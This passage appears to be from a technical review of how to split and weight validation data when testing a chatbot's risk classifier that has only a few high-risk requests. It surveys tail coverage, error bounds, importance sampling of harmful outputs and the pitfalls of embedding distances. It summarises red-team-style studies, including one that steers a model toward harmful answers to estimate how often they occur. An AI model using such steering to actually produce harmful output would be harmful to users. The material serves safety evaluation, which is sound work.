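vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1 )

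When all the remaining cases have the same chance of being chosen, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1, as in an ordinary average. A case with a higher chance than this gets a lower weight. With suitable probabilities, the estimate can vary much less than one from a random sample of the same size. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same correction to language model evaluation.

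Weights can also correct conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration case by how common its input is among future cases relative to the calibration set. This version doesn't apply directly to the half-and-half set, because the team selected cases by risk band and a new request's band is unknown. For a Kennard-Stone leftover set, no finite weight can represent regions where the set has no cases.

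### Weighting by a model of the errors

Without selection probabilities, a team can instead make assumptions about how errors vary. Fekhari and colleagues treat the model's error as a Gaussian process, a random function of the input. Its average is zero, and a kernel determines how similar the errors at two inputs are likely to be. If the model reproduces its training targets exactly, its error is zero at every training case, and larger errors become more likely farther from those cases.

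Let K(x, x′) be the covariance between the errors at two inputs once the training cases are known. The method uses

K̄(x, x′) = 2 K(x, x′)² + K(x, x) K(x′, x′)

The weights for the validation cases are w = K̄⁻¹p, where K̄ contains the values for all pairs of validation cases, and pᵢ is the average of K̄ between validation case i and the inputs on which the model will be used. The estimated mean squared error is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by its weight. A validation case far from the training cases tends to get less weight, because it represents the worst errors rather than typical ones. Two validation cases close together share weight.

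The method was designed mainly for validation sets that are too hard. An earlier paper, *Validation design I* (2021), found that random and space-filling validation sets seriously overestimated the error when every case had the same weight. Fekhari and colleagues tested the weights on three mathematical functions, using up to 50 validation points and a reference value from a million random points. Weighting usually brought the estimate closer to the reference. It improved the estimates most clearly for kernel herding and a space-filling method, and changed them little for support points. Kernel herding still did badly for one of the nine models.

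Another test used 1,000 simulations of a nuclear reactor accident. The weighted estimate was close to the median estimate from 1,000 random splits, but the true value was unknown. The split in this test used only the inputs, partly because a split that also uses targets may put the most different targets on opposite sides.

A team that uses these weights needs a description of the future inputs that is separate from its pool. If it uses the 1,000 pooled requests instead, and the model fits its training cases exactly, the formula gives each of the 200 validation cases a weight of 1/1,000. This is equivalent to counting the error on the 800 training cases as zero, so the estimated error is a fifth of the ordinary validation average.

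The assumptions also fit a risk classifier poorly. The classifier's error on each attack is either 0 or 1, whereas the Gaussian process describes errors that vary continuously around zero. The result depends on the kernel and on the distance over which it treats errors as related, which Fekhari and colleagues set by rules of thumb. In a region with no validation cases, the estimate comes entirely from the assumptions.

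### Splits that are dissimilar on purpose

A team may want to know how its classifier would handle a kind of request that is absent from the training data. A validation set that resembles the training set can't measure this, so researchers sometimes deliberately make the two sets different. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation and that random splits can give optimistic estimates.

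The clearest AI example is *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which trained a simple classifier to detect malicious prompts from the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts came from several public datasets. The paper measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random, but 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset not used in training. The classifier therefore misranked 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%, about 22 times as many. Prompts from the same dataset share patterns unrelated to malice, and the classifier can use these patterns when a random split puts prompts from that dataset in both the training and test sets.

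In *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance*, Catania, Guerra and colleagues (2022) compared several such splits for detecting botnets (networks of hijacked computers), using data from 19 recordings of network traffic. They made 25 pairs of training and test sets with each splitting method and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on botnet and normal traffic.

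| How the test set was chosen | Median balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 |
| Whole recordings held back | 0.85 |
| Whole clusters held back | 0.82 |
| Cases most dissimilar from a starting set | 0.75 |

Catania and colleagues suggest that 0.75 could be the worst performance to expect, but they had no newer traffic to test on, so they couldn't show which of the four figures is closest to performance in use. A lower score is not necessarily more accurate, because a dissimilar split will underestimate performance if next month's requests resemble this month's.

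Both kinds of performance can be measured together. *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models* (2022) did this for search systems by using k-means to sort training and test queries into five groups. The researchers trained the system on four groups, then tested it separately on test queries from those four and from the fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different group each time, so every test query was used in both measurements.

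*Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022) points out that if one cluster contains 90% of the cases, holding that whole cluster out of training mainly measures the effect of having little training data. The clusters also depend on how the inputs are represented and on the random start of k-means, so the paper recommends publishing the clusters.

Holding back a cluster can also remove most of the high-risk requests from training. If six of the ten high-risk requests are about malicious code and form one cluster, holding it back leaves the classifier with only four high-risk examples. A poor result on the six could mean that the classifier can't generalize to malicious code, or that four examples were too few. To find out which, the team could also train a classifier on four high-risk requests that include some about code and test it on the remaining code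 requests.

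## How well the methods cover the high-risk tail

To check how well a split covers the ten high-risk requests, a team has to look at them separately from the rest of the pool, which it can do before training anything.

### Measuring tail coverage

The simplest measure is the number of high-risk cases in each set. One split may be lucky, so the team can repeat the split many times and compute the standard deviation of the count. For the ten high-risk requests and a 20% validation set, the standard deviation is 1.26 with random splitting and zero with stratification by risk band. A deterministic method such as Kennard-Stone gives the same split every time, but a team could leave out a random tenth of the cases before each run to see how much the count depends on which cases are in the pool.

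A count doesn't show whether the held-back high-risk cases resemble the others. For that, the team can measure the distance from each high-risk case to the nearest high-risk case in the validation set. If H is the set of all high-risk cases and V is the validation set, then for each case i in H

t(i) = min over j in both V and H of d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The restriction to high-risk cases matters because a harmless validation case can be close to a high-risk one. Suppose the validation set in the six-case example is C and D. The nearest high-risk validation case to E is C, four units away. Without the restriction, E would look well covered because D, which is harmless, is only one unit away.

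The ten high-risk requests show how this measure distinguishes between splits that hold back the same number of them. Six requests concern malicious code, three concern toxic chemicals and one concerns a pathogen. The team holds back two of the ten. As before, the distance between two requests is 0 if they are of the same kind and 1 if they are not.

| High-risk requests held back | Average of t over all ten |
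|---|---|
| One code, one chemical | 0.1 |
| One code, one pathogen | 0.3 |
| Two code | 0.4 |
| One chemical, one pathogen | 0.6 |
| Two chemical | 0.7 |

A stratified random split scores 0.30 on average over all 45 possible pairs. Matching distributions within the risk band always picks one code and one chemical request, so it scores 0.1. The largest distance is 1 in every row, because two requests can't cover three kinds. The team should compute the same distances for the training set, since a classifier also needs training examples of each kind.

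The last measure compares high quantiles of the risk score in the validation set and the pool. Suppose again that 990 scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and ten from 0.5 to 1, and that the validation set has only low-risk requests. The 99.5th percentile is about 0.75 in the pool and 0.5 in the validation set, a gap of 0.25 that barely affects the energy distance. But at the 95th percentile the gap is only about 0.005, so the team has to choose a quantile inside the tail. In a validation set of 200, the top 0.5% is a single request, so one score can change the gap a lot. If the targets are only 0 or 1, quantiles give no information beyond the count.

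### The insurance simulation

Guo and colleagues simulated 10,000 insurance policies, with a single input that influenced the losses. A validation set should receive 90 extreme losses. They compared random splitting with SPlit over 100 repeats, directly measuring how many extreme losses the validation set received and how much that number varied.

| | Random split | SPlit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of extreme losses held back | 89.86 | 89.77 |
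| Standard deviation of that number | 7.72 | 1.28 |
| Average error in the fitted slope | 0.0059 | 0.0015 |
| Standard deviation of the slope error | 0.0044 | 0.0011 |

Both averages are close to 90, so neither method systematically favoured one side of the split, but the count varied a sixth as much with SPlit as with random splitting. About 95% of random splits would put between 75 and 105 extreme losses in the validation set, compared with about 87 to 92 for SPlit.

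Stratifying by risk band would have done even better on this measure, with exactly 90 extreme losses every time, but it controls only the bands that someone has defined. For example, a stratified split would hold back an average of nine of the 30 largest losses, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. SPlit might keep that number steadier because it matches the whole distribution, but Guo and colleagues report only one threshold.

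The slope describes how strongly the input affects the average loss. Its true value was 0.2252, so the typical error was 2.6% of that with random splitting and 0.7% with SPlit. This gain is suspiciously large. A good split can make a training set of 7,000 policies behave like the full 10,000, but it can't add information that the full pool lacks. If each repeat had used newly simulated policies, a model fitted to all 10,000 would still have had a typical error of about 0.0049, judging by the result for random splits. SPlit's error of 0.0015 suggests that the repeats divided the same pool, and that the slope in this pool happened to be close to the true one. Even an accurate slope doesn't show that the model predicts extreme losses well.

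It is also unclear how much steadier the count would be for the 1,000 requests, because the simulation had far more extreme cases and far fewer columns than a pool of embedded requests would have. The simulation included only two splitting methods, neither of which was Kennard-Stone, SPXY or Duplex.

Guo and colleagues then used SPlit in a new data-preparation procedure on 67,856 real car insurance policies from Australia. The new procedure's lowest test error was 0.07% below the lowest from their earlier procedure. The new procedure also selected features differently, so the split may not have caused even this small gain. The researchers didn't report a separate error for extreme losses.

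### Floods in hydrology

Hydrologists have a similar problem when they predict river flow from rainfall, because floods make up little of the record. In *On how data are partitioned in model development and evaluation*, Maier, Zheng and colleagues (2023) compare training data to a student's homework and validation data to the exam. A student whose homework was all about groundwater would learn little about rivers, and an exam without river questions couldn't reveal that. Maier and colleagues call it vital for the training data to include every relevant kind of event, and ideal for the validation data to do so too. A team that only wants to test an existing risk classifier could reverse these priorities, because it has nothing to train.

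Hydrologists usually train on the first 60% or 70% of the record and validate on the rest. Maier and colleagues suggest that hydrologists do this because it imitates how people use a finished model. But if floods cluster in the later years, the training data contains hardly any.

Attacks on a chatbot can cluster in the same way. If eight of the ten high-risk requests came from one campaign in the final week, a split by date would leave at most two for training. That split would fairly test how the classifier handles a sudden campaign, but it would be a poor guide to how well the classifier could learn to detect high-risk requests.

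Maier and colleagues also describe a trade-off between deterministic and random methods. A deterministic method such as Duplex puts an extreme event in the same set every time, so any resulting difference between the two sets is permanent. A method with a random step can put the event in either set, and the difference shrinks when the researcher averages over many splits, but each split gives a somewhat different result. The single pathogen request presents this choice. They mention the option of using several splits to estimate performance, then training the final model on all the data. The final classifier would then learn from the pathogen request, but the earlier scores would all come from different classifiers.

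Their paper argues from principle and reports no experiment. Zheng, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *On lack of robustness in hydrological model development*, had already blamed unreliable models on a lack of guidelines for choosing the two sets. The largest comparison here is *Rethinking the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, a University of Waterloo thesis that tested 44 splitting methods on 463 river catchments in the United States. It judges models by their performance over whole testing periods, including how often a split correctly predicts success or failure in those periods. These measures can show whether the choice of split matters for river models in general, but not which method divides floods best.

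### Protecting rare classes before calibration

Conformal prediction can meet its target overall while missing it for a rare class. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, found an example in skin image diagnosis. The system gives a list of possible diagnoses that should contain the correct one 95% of the time. An existing method reached 96.4% overall but only 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a skin condition that can develop into cancer. These figures exclude images that the system would refer to a doctor.

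Their remedy relies on using separate data for each decision. They divided 10,015 skin images into five groups of about 2,000, keeping related images of the same lesion together. One group served as a reference for judging whether a new image was unusual, one set the rule for referring images to a doctor, and one was for testing. The other two groups protect the weak classes:

1. On the validation group, check how often the list contains the correct diagnosis for each disease, using five-fold cross-validation.
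2. Mark a disease for protection if the rate is below 90%, or if fewer than ten usable validation images show it.
3. Fix the list of protected diseases before opening the calibration group.
4. On the calibration group, compute a separate threshold for each protected disease, and use it whenever it is more generous than the ordinary one.

Step 2 protects very rare diseases by default, because a few images can't show that a disease is safe to leave unprotected. It can also catch common diseases that the model handles badly. Step 3 keeps the guarantee valid. If the calibration errors were also used to choose which diseases to protect, they would no longer be a fair sample for setting the threshold.

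Akhtar and Tanveer tested the method on two collections of images from other sources, using four vision-language models. On the first collection, the list contained the correct diagnosis for the worst-served disease 97.0% of the time on average, compared with 86.4% for the existing method. But the list averaged 6.71 of the seven diseases, so it ruled out almost nothing, and the system referred 13.2% of images to a doctor. On the second collection, the list averaged 4.99 of five diseases. The guarantee didn't formally apply to either collection, because it requires new images of a protected disease to be exchangeable with the calibration images of that disease.

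For a 95% guarantee, the separate threshold also needs at least 19 calibration cases of the protected class to be finite. With n cases, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1) × 0.95⌉-th smallest error. When n = 18, that is the nineteenth smallest, but there are only 18 errors, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and always includes the class in the list. If a team used the ten high-risk requests to set this threshold, the guarantee would hold, but only because the method would mark every request as possibly high-risk, and the team would have to review them all.

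### What a few high-risk cases can show

A similar limit applies to any error rate measured on the tail. Suppose the classifier misses a share p of all high-risk requests. The chance that it catches all of n independently drawn ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any higher miss rate, a perfect result would happen less than 5% of the time.

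| High-risk cases checked, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the classifier misses none of n high-risk requests, the upper bound on its miss rate is roughly 3/n for larger samples. With 20 requests, the upper bound is 14% if it misses none and about 22% if it misses one.

No way of splitting the ten high-risk requests avoids this problem. With two in validation, a perfect result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%. With eight, the bound falls to 31%, but only two are left for training. Even with all ten in validation, the bound would be 26%. Cross-validation checks all ten while still using them for training, but it tests several slightly different classifiers, so the 26% bound is only a rough guide.

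The formula also assumes that the checked cases are independent draws from the high-risk requests the classifier will receive. The cases that Kennard-Stone or SPXY leaves over don't meet this assumption, and neither do near-copies. If 20 requests all use the same attack template, classifying them all correctly is little more evidence than classifying one correctly, for which the upper bound is 95%.

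The pool may also be missing some kinds of high-risk request entirely. If one kind makes up 10% of all high-risk requests, ten independent draws have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of including none of it. By the same upper-bound formula, a kind absent from ten high-risk requests could still account for up to 26% of them in future. Distance-based methods can only rearrange the cases in the pool, so they can't test the classifier on a kind that isn't there.

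### Collecting more high-risk cases

To reduce the upper bound to 5%, the team needs 59 independent high-risk requests in validation. If 1% of requests are high-risk, reviewers would have to read about 5,900 requests to find that many. For a bound of 1%, they would have to read about 30,000.

Targeted collection can reduce this work. Suppose a simple keyword filter flags 5% of requests, and these include 80% of the high-risk ones. About 16% of the flagged requests are then high-risk, so reviewers would find 59 high-risk requests after reading about 370. But a classifier may also miss the other 20%, because they avoid obvious words. The team therefore also needs a random sample of unflagged requests, and can use the selection probabilities to weight the results. Asking testers to write new kinds of dangerous requests may reveal weaknesses that existing requests would not, but the upper bound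 then applies to the testers' requests rather than to those users send.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested diagnostic systems on 2,000 records sampled from a database of 10,374 patients. At least 4,780 patients in the database had a disease that affects fewer than one person in 100,000, so there were plenty of very rare cases to test. Eight small language models put the correct disease first in about 40% of the less rare cases but at most 4.6% of the very rare ones. An average over all patients would hide most of this difference.

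The drop was smaller when the researchers gave equal weight to every disease instead of every patient, but accuracy on very rare diseases was still two to six times lower than on the less rare ones. A few diseases with many patients can dominate a per-patient average, just as one popular attack template can dominate a collection of high-risk requests. A team that collects hundreds of new cases should report how many distinct kinds of case they cover.

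### Estimating rare outputs with importance sampling

More requests help to test a classifier, but a team may also want to know how often the chatbot gives a harmful answer. Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Testing only one answer per request can miss the harmful ones. If a chatbot gets a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give about one harmful answer a day.

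In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much more harmful behaviour repeated sampling reveals. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training, and used another model to judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

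Generating 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They drew answers from a modified model that was more likely to be harmful, then corrected for the modification. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability under the modified model, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then the estimated probability of harm from k answers is

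(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the modified model does so 20% of the time. A sample of 500 answers from the original has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. The same number from the modified model would contain about 100. If each of these has a weight of 0.0005, the estimate of the original's harmful rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, which is 0.0001, the correct value. The typical error would be about 9% of that value. In practice the weights differ from answer to answer, which makes the error larger.

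To build the modified model, Angell and colleagues compared the original's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples. They added the average difference to the activations as the model wrote, which made harmful answers more likely. A modified model that differs too much from the original gives very uneven weights, so they limited the change by blending the two models' word probabilities and, optionally, switching to the original after the first part of an answer. They chose the settings using 10% of the requests.

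The method gave similar results to ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For most requests, the estimate from 1,000 modified answers was close to the estimate from 10,000 ordinary ones. This comparison isn't very precise at the lowest probabilities, because if the true probability is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 ordinary answers include no harmful ones.

To use this version of the method, an evaluation team would need access to the model's internals and the probability of each answer under both models. It would also need a very accurate judge. If the true rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, those mistakes would add about ten times the true rate to the estimate. The estimate can also be too low if the original model sometimes fails in a way that the modified model rarely does.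 The formula is still unbiased, but most samples would contain none of those failures, and a few would contain one with a very large weight.

Importance sampling gives more information about each known request, but it doesn't add independent requests. A thousand answers to the pathogen request can show how often the chatbot answers that wording harmfully, but Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to extrapolate from their test requests to the average and worst-case risk on unseen ones. This requires test requests that represent the unseen ones, so it can't account for a kind of attack that the team has never collected.

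## Why distances between learned representations can mislead

The examples of tail coverage assumed that the distance between two high-risk requests was 0 if they were of the same kind and 1 if they were not. A team with real requests has to compute distances from text, usually with a neural network, and these can differ greatly from the assumed values. Chemists tested most of the splitting methods on spectra and molecules, where each number describes something measurable, but a single number in an embedding usually doesn't.

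### From text to distance

An embedding model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. Layers then adjust each list using the other tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers in a text about rivers and a text about loans. The last step, pooling, produces one list for the whole text by averaging the tokens' lists or keeping only one of them, such as the last token's. This final list typically contains from a few hundred to several thousand numbers, according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026).

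Developers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Many models scale every embedding to length one. The squared Euclidean distance between two such embeddings is then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

For unit-length embeddings, one minus the cosine similarity is half the squared Euclidean distance, so pairs with a higher cosine similarity are always closer in Euclidean distance. Kennard-Stone only checks which of two distances is larger, so it gives the same split with either measure, apart from ties. The guaranteed factor of two for the covering radius becomes four if the team measures the radius as one minus the cosine similarity, because squaring the distance also squares the factor.

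The choice between Euclidean distance and one minus the cosine similarity can change an SPXY split, because SPXY adds the input distance to a target distance. For unit-length vectors, cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to Euclidean distances of about 0.45 and 1, so the second distance is about twice the first. With one minus the cosine similarity, the distances are 0.1 and 0.5, and the second is five times the first.

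### When all distances are nearly equal

Random points in a space with many dimensions are nearly all the same distance apart, an effect called concentration. Suppose an embedding has m coordinates, each an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The difference between two requests in one coordinate has a variance of 2, so its square has an average of 2 and a variance of 8. Applying Lopez Fune's approximation to the sum over all m coordinates gives

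average distance ≈ √(2m)

standard deviation ≈ √(8 / (4 × 2)) = 1

The average distance grows with the number of dimensions, but the standard deviation doesn't. With 768 dimensions, distances average about 39.2 with a standard deviation of about 1. Among the 1,000 requests, even the closest pair would be about 35 apart, and the farthest about 44. Scaling the embeddings to unit length doesn't help, because the distances would then average about 1.41 with a standard deviation of less than 2% of that.

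SPXY divides each input distance by the largest one. In this example, the scaled input term lies between about 0.85 and 0.94 for 95% of pairs, while the target term can range from 0 to 1. Two requests whose risk scores differ by 0.25 always count as farther apart than two with equal scores, whatever the requests are about. The selection therefore depends mostly on the target.

With targets of 0 and 1, SPXY soon compares each remaining request only with training cases of its own class. A high-risk request has at most nine such cases, while an ordinary one soon has hundreds. The nearest of several hundred random points is usually closer than the nearest of nine, so the high-risk requests seem less well covered. SPXY will therefore almost certainly put all ten in training long before it fills the 800 places, which leaves none for validation.

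A team can reduce the target's influence by lowering its weight. It could also subtract the shortest input distance before scaling, which in this example has the same effect as a target weight of about 0.2. But if the pool contains two identical requests, the shortest distance is zero and the subtraction changes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation of the distances avoids this problem. These corrections add no information, however, and in this example the differences between input distances are pure noise.

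Real embeddings are less extreme, because their coordinates are correlated and have unequal variances. If λₐ is the variance along principal component a, the effective number of dimensions is

m = (Σₐ λₐ)² / Σₐ λₐ²

For normally distributed data, the standard deviation of the distances is about 1/√(2m) of their average, where m is the effective number of dimensions. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured m as a share of all dimensions for 19 models. Those shares imply that BGE-large has about 128 effective dimensions out of 1,024, and E5-Mistral-7B about 33 out of 4,096. By the formula, the standard deviation would be about 6% of the average distance for BGE-large and 12% for E5-Mistral-7B, compared with 2.6% for 768 independent coordinates. With 33 effective dimensions, SPXY's input term would range from about 0.46 to 0.77 for most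 pairs, enough to affect many of its choices.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, used a different method, based on each text's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Using 10,000 Wikipedia passages, they estimated that embeddings from five models with up to 4,096 coordinates had between 11 and 81 effective dimensions. They also found that keeping only the first 128 of one model's 3,584 coordinates lowered its clustering score by about 0.8 points. Dropping coordinates saves a lot of memory, but it may not make the distances much more distinct, since the full embedding already has few effective dimensions.

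Concentration of distances also makes neighbours unstable. In Lopez Fune's experiments with 500 synthetic points, small changes to the points altered more of their nearest-neighbour lists as the number of dimensions rose. Lopez Fune deliberately left out real text, so the experiments show the effect of dimension alone and don't measure how unstable a particular embedding model is.

### A few coordinates can dominate

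The variance of an embedding is often concentrated in a few directions, a property called anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces this finding to Mu and Viswanath, who found in 2018 that the dominant directions in word embeddings reflected how common a word was rather than what it meant. Parupudi's measurements show that the degree of anisotropy varies greatly between models.

| Model | Average cosine similarity of random pairs | Variance in the largest coordinate | Effective share of dimensions |
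|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% | 37.1% |

GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B are plain language models, while developers trained the other four to compare texts. A coordinate's share of the variance is also its share of the average squared distance, so a single coordinate accounts for 41% of the average squared distance between GPT-2 embeddings. Kennard-Stone would start with requests at the two ends of that coordinate, whether or not the coordinate is related to risk.

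A high average cosine similarity alone doesn't show that a few coordinates dominate. In E5-large, random pairs have an average similarity of 0.696, but no coordinate dominates. Its embeddings could share a large offset, which raises every cosine similarity but doesn't affect the difference between two embeddings. A team can remove such an offset by subtracting the pool's average embedding from each embedding before scaling to unit length.

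Parupudi compared the models' cosine similarities with standard labels for how similar sentence pairs are in meaning. For the nine models with the most uneven embeddings, the average rank correlation was 0.324, and removing the ten most dominant directions raised it to 0.417. Removing ten random directions had little effect. For the ten more even models, removing the dominant directions lowered the correlation by 0.014 because those directions contained useful information. Switching to Euclidean distance didn't help either group. The rank-based metric, which compares the order of the coordinates instead of their values, improved the correlation by 0.053 for the uneven models.

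Whitening is a more thorough correction. It rescales the embeddings so that the Euclidean distance between them equals the Mahalanobis distance between the originals. The team would have to estimate about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances for the 4,096 coordinates, and 1,000 requests are too few to do that reliably. At most 999 components have any variance in the pool. If the team keeps all 999, every pair of requests ends up exactly √1998, or about 44.7, apart, so Kennard-Stone can't use distance to choose between requests.

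Keeping a few dozen components and estimating them from a much larger pool is safer. Whitening doesn't need labels, so the team can use every request it has stored. But whitening also increases concentration, because it gives equal weight to every component it keeps. With 50 components, distances vary by about 10% of their average, and with 768 they are back to about 2.6%. An even spread also isn't a goal in itself, since *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) notes that its link to performance is complex and that nobody has yet established cause and effect.

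### Hubs

Some embeddings are near neighbours of a great many others, while some are near neighbours of none. Researchers call the popular ones hubs and the others antihubs. In a cloud of high-dimensional points centred on zero, two random points are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem

‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

A point with a small ‖x‖ is therefore relatively close to every other point, even those it has nothing in common with. Kennard-Stone tends to select training points far from the centre and leave hubs for validation, where they seem close to many training cases. Hubs also distort measures of coverage. If one high-risk request in the validation set is a hub, many other high-risk requests will seem well covered even though they describe quite different attacks.

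Some points in an embedding are hubs, meaning they are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of other points, for 17 combinations of dataset and embedding model. The 1% of points that were the most frequent neighbours appeared 4.4 to 16.6 times as often as the average point, compared with slightly more than twice as often when there are no hubs. Between 9% and 31% of points never appeared. These were embeddings of images and music, but hubs also occur in text. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) embedded 100,000 documents with BGE-large and built a detector for hubs that an attacker might plant. It flagged 86% of the 1,000 most frequently retrieved ordinary documents and about 1% of random ones.

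Pooling can make hubs much worse. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 searches over 100,000 passages and kept ten results for each. The searches could return at most 69,800 different passages, so at least 30% had to go unretrieved. With a pooling method that keeps only the embedding of a special marker token, 97.45% of the passages were never retrieved.

Scaling to unit length removes differences in ‖x‖ and almost eliminates hubs in synthetic normal data, as *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) showed. On real embeddings, Salvy and colleagues found a smaller benefit. It reduced the average advantage of the top 1% from 8.8 times to 6.0 times. Local scaling reduced it to 3.1 times, by replacing each distance with

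d′(i, j) = d(i, j) / √(μᵢ μⱼ)

where μᵢ is the average distance from case i to its nearest neighbours. Applying the correction repeatedly brought the figure down to 1.7.

Local scaling was not designed for splitting, and it makes isolated cases look less isolated. In the six-case example, let μ be the distance to the single nearest neighbour: 1 for A, B, D and E, 2 for C and 3 for F. The distance between A and F falls from 10 to 5.8, while the distance between A and E stays at 7. Kennard-Stone now starts with A and E, then adds C and F, which puts both high-risk cases in the training set. The covering-radius guarantee also requires the triangle inequality, which the scaled distances may violate.

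### Similar topics, different risks

An even embedding without hubs can still measure the wrong kind of similarity. Most embedding models learn to place texts with related meanings close together, and a dangerous request often shares its topic with a harmless one. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists several kinds of harmless request that look dangerous, including those that contain a word with two meanings, use a violent figure of speech, or apply a dangerous verb to a harmless object. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program is an example. Conversely, *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a filter based on BGE embeddings, reports that harmful prompts framed as research or education fall between the harmful and harmless groups. Requests may also group by length or language, neither of which makes a request dangerous.

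*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's response is safer the closer it is to the average embedding of known safe responses. Across two collections with human labels and four embedding models, closeness had an AUC between 0.457 and 0.545, where 0.5 is chance, so it was almost useless. Comparing responses along the direction from the average unsafe response to the average safe one raised the AUC to between 0.588 and 0.738, so the embeddings did contain some information about safety. The experiment measured distances from responses to an average, so it is only indirect evidence about distances between individual requests.

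Distances can obscure differences that a trained classifier can easily detect. In the example with 768 independent coordinates, suppose harmful and harmless requests differ only along one direction, by three standard deviations. A classifier using only that direction would have an AUC of about 0.98. The average distance between a harmful and a harmless request would be 39.3, compared with 39.2 for two requests of the same class. Because most of the distance comes from random variation in the other 767 directions, a harmful request would be closer to a random harmful request than to a random harmless one only about 54% of the time.

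*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports a similarly accurate classifier, a six-layer network trained on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.981. That result doesn't show that harmful prompts are close together in activation space.

Distances between embeddings may sometimes separate safe answers from unsafe ones. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) plotted embeddings of a model's answers to three dangerous prompts. Safe and unsafe answers formed clearly separate clusters in two of the plots and overlapped more in the third. Answers to the same prompt have roughly the same topic, so one of the main ways they can differ is in whether they are refusals or harmful answers. In a pool of requests on many topics, that difference may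 be much harder to see.

A team could learn a better distance from labelled examples by giving more weight to the directions that separate harmful from harmless requests, but ten high-risk requests are too few for this. Kadadekar needed between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe responses to recover most of the ranking. The team could use a public dataset instead, but the learned directions may then reflect that dataset's wording, as happened with the malicious-prompt classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

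### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

A neural network keeps the differences between inputs that helped it during training and may discard the rest. If a new input differs from familiar ones only in ways that the network discards, it gets nearly the same embedding as they do. This is called feature collapse, and it is especially dangerous for rare cases. A new kind of attack could have nearly the same embedding as a group of ordinary requests, so Kennard-Stone would treat it as already covered. The team might not notice, because a coverage check based on the same embeddings would also show that the attack had close neighbours.

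A related failure occurs in models that process both text and images. In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B the same question about every image: how to make the item shown. Some images showed safe objects such as chairs, and others showed firearms or explosives. They measured how well the model's internal representations separated the two groups, using the squared difference between the group averages relative to the variation within each group. The separation was low in every layer, which they attribute to the model giving too little attention to the dangerous part of the image. A team that used these representations to split its cases could mistake a question about a chair and a question about a bomb for near-duplicates.

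Adding a short written description of the image to the question increased the separation. Using the descriptions without the images worked less well than using both. The experiment shows only that the model's representations can lose a difference that is obvious to a person, not that the model confuses unfamiliar images with familiar ones.

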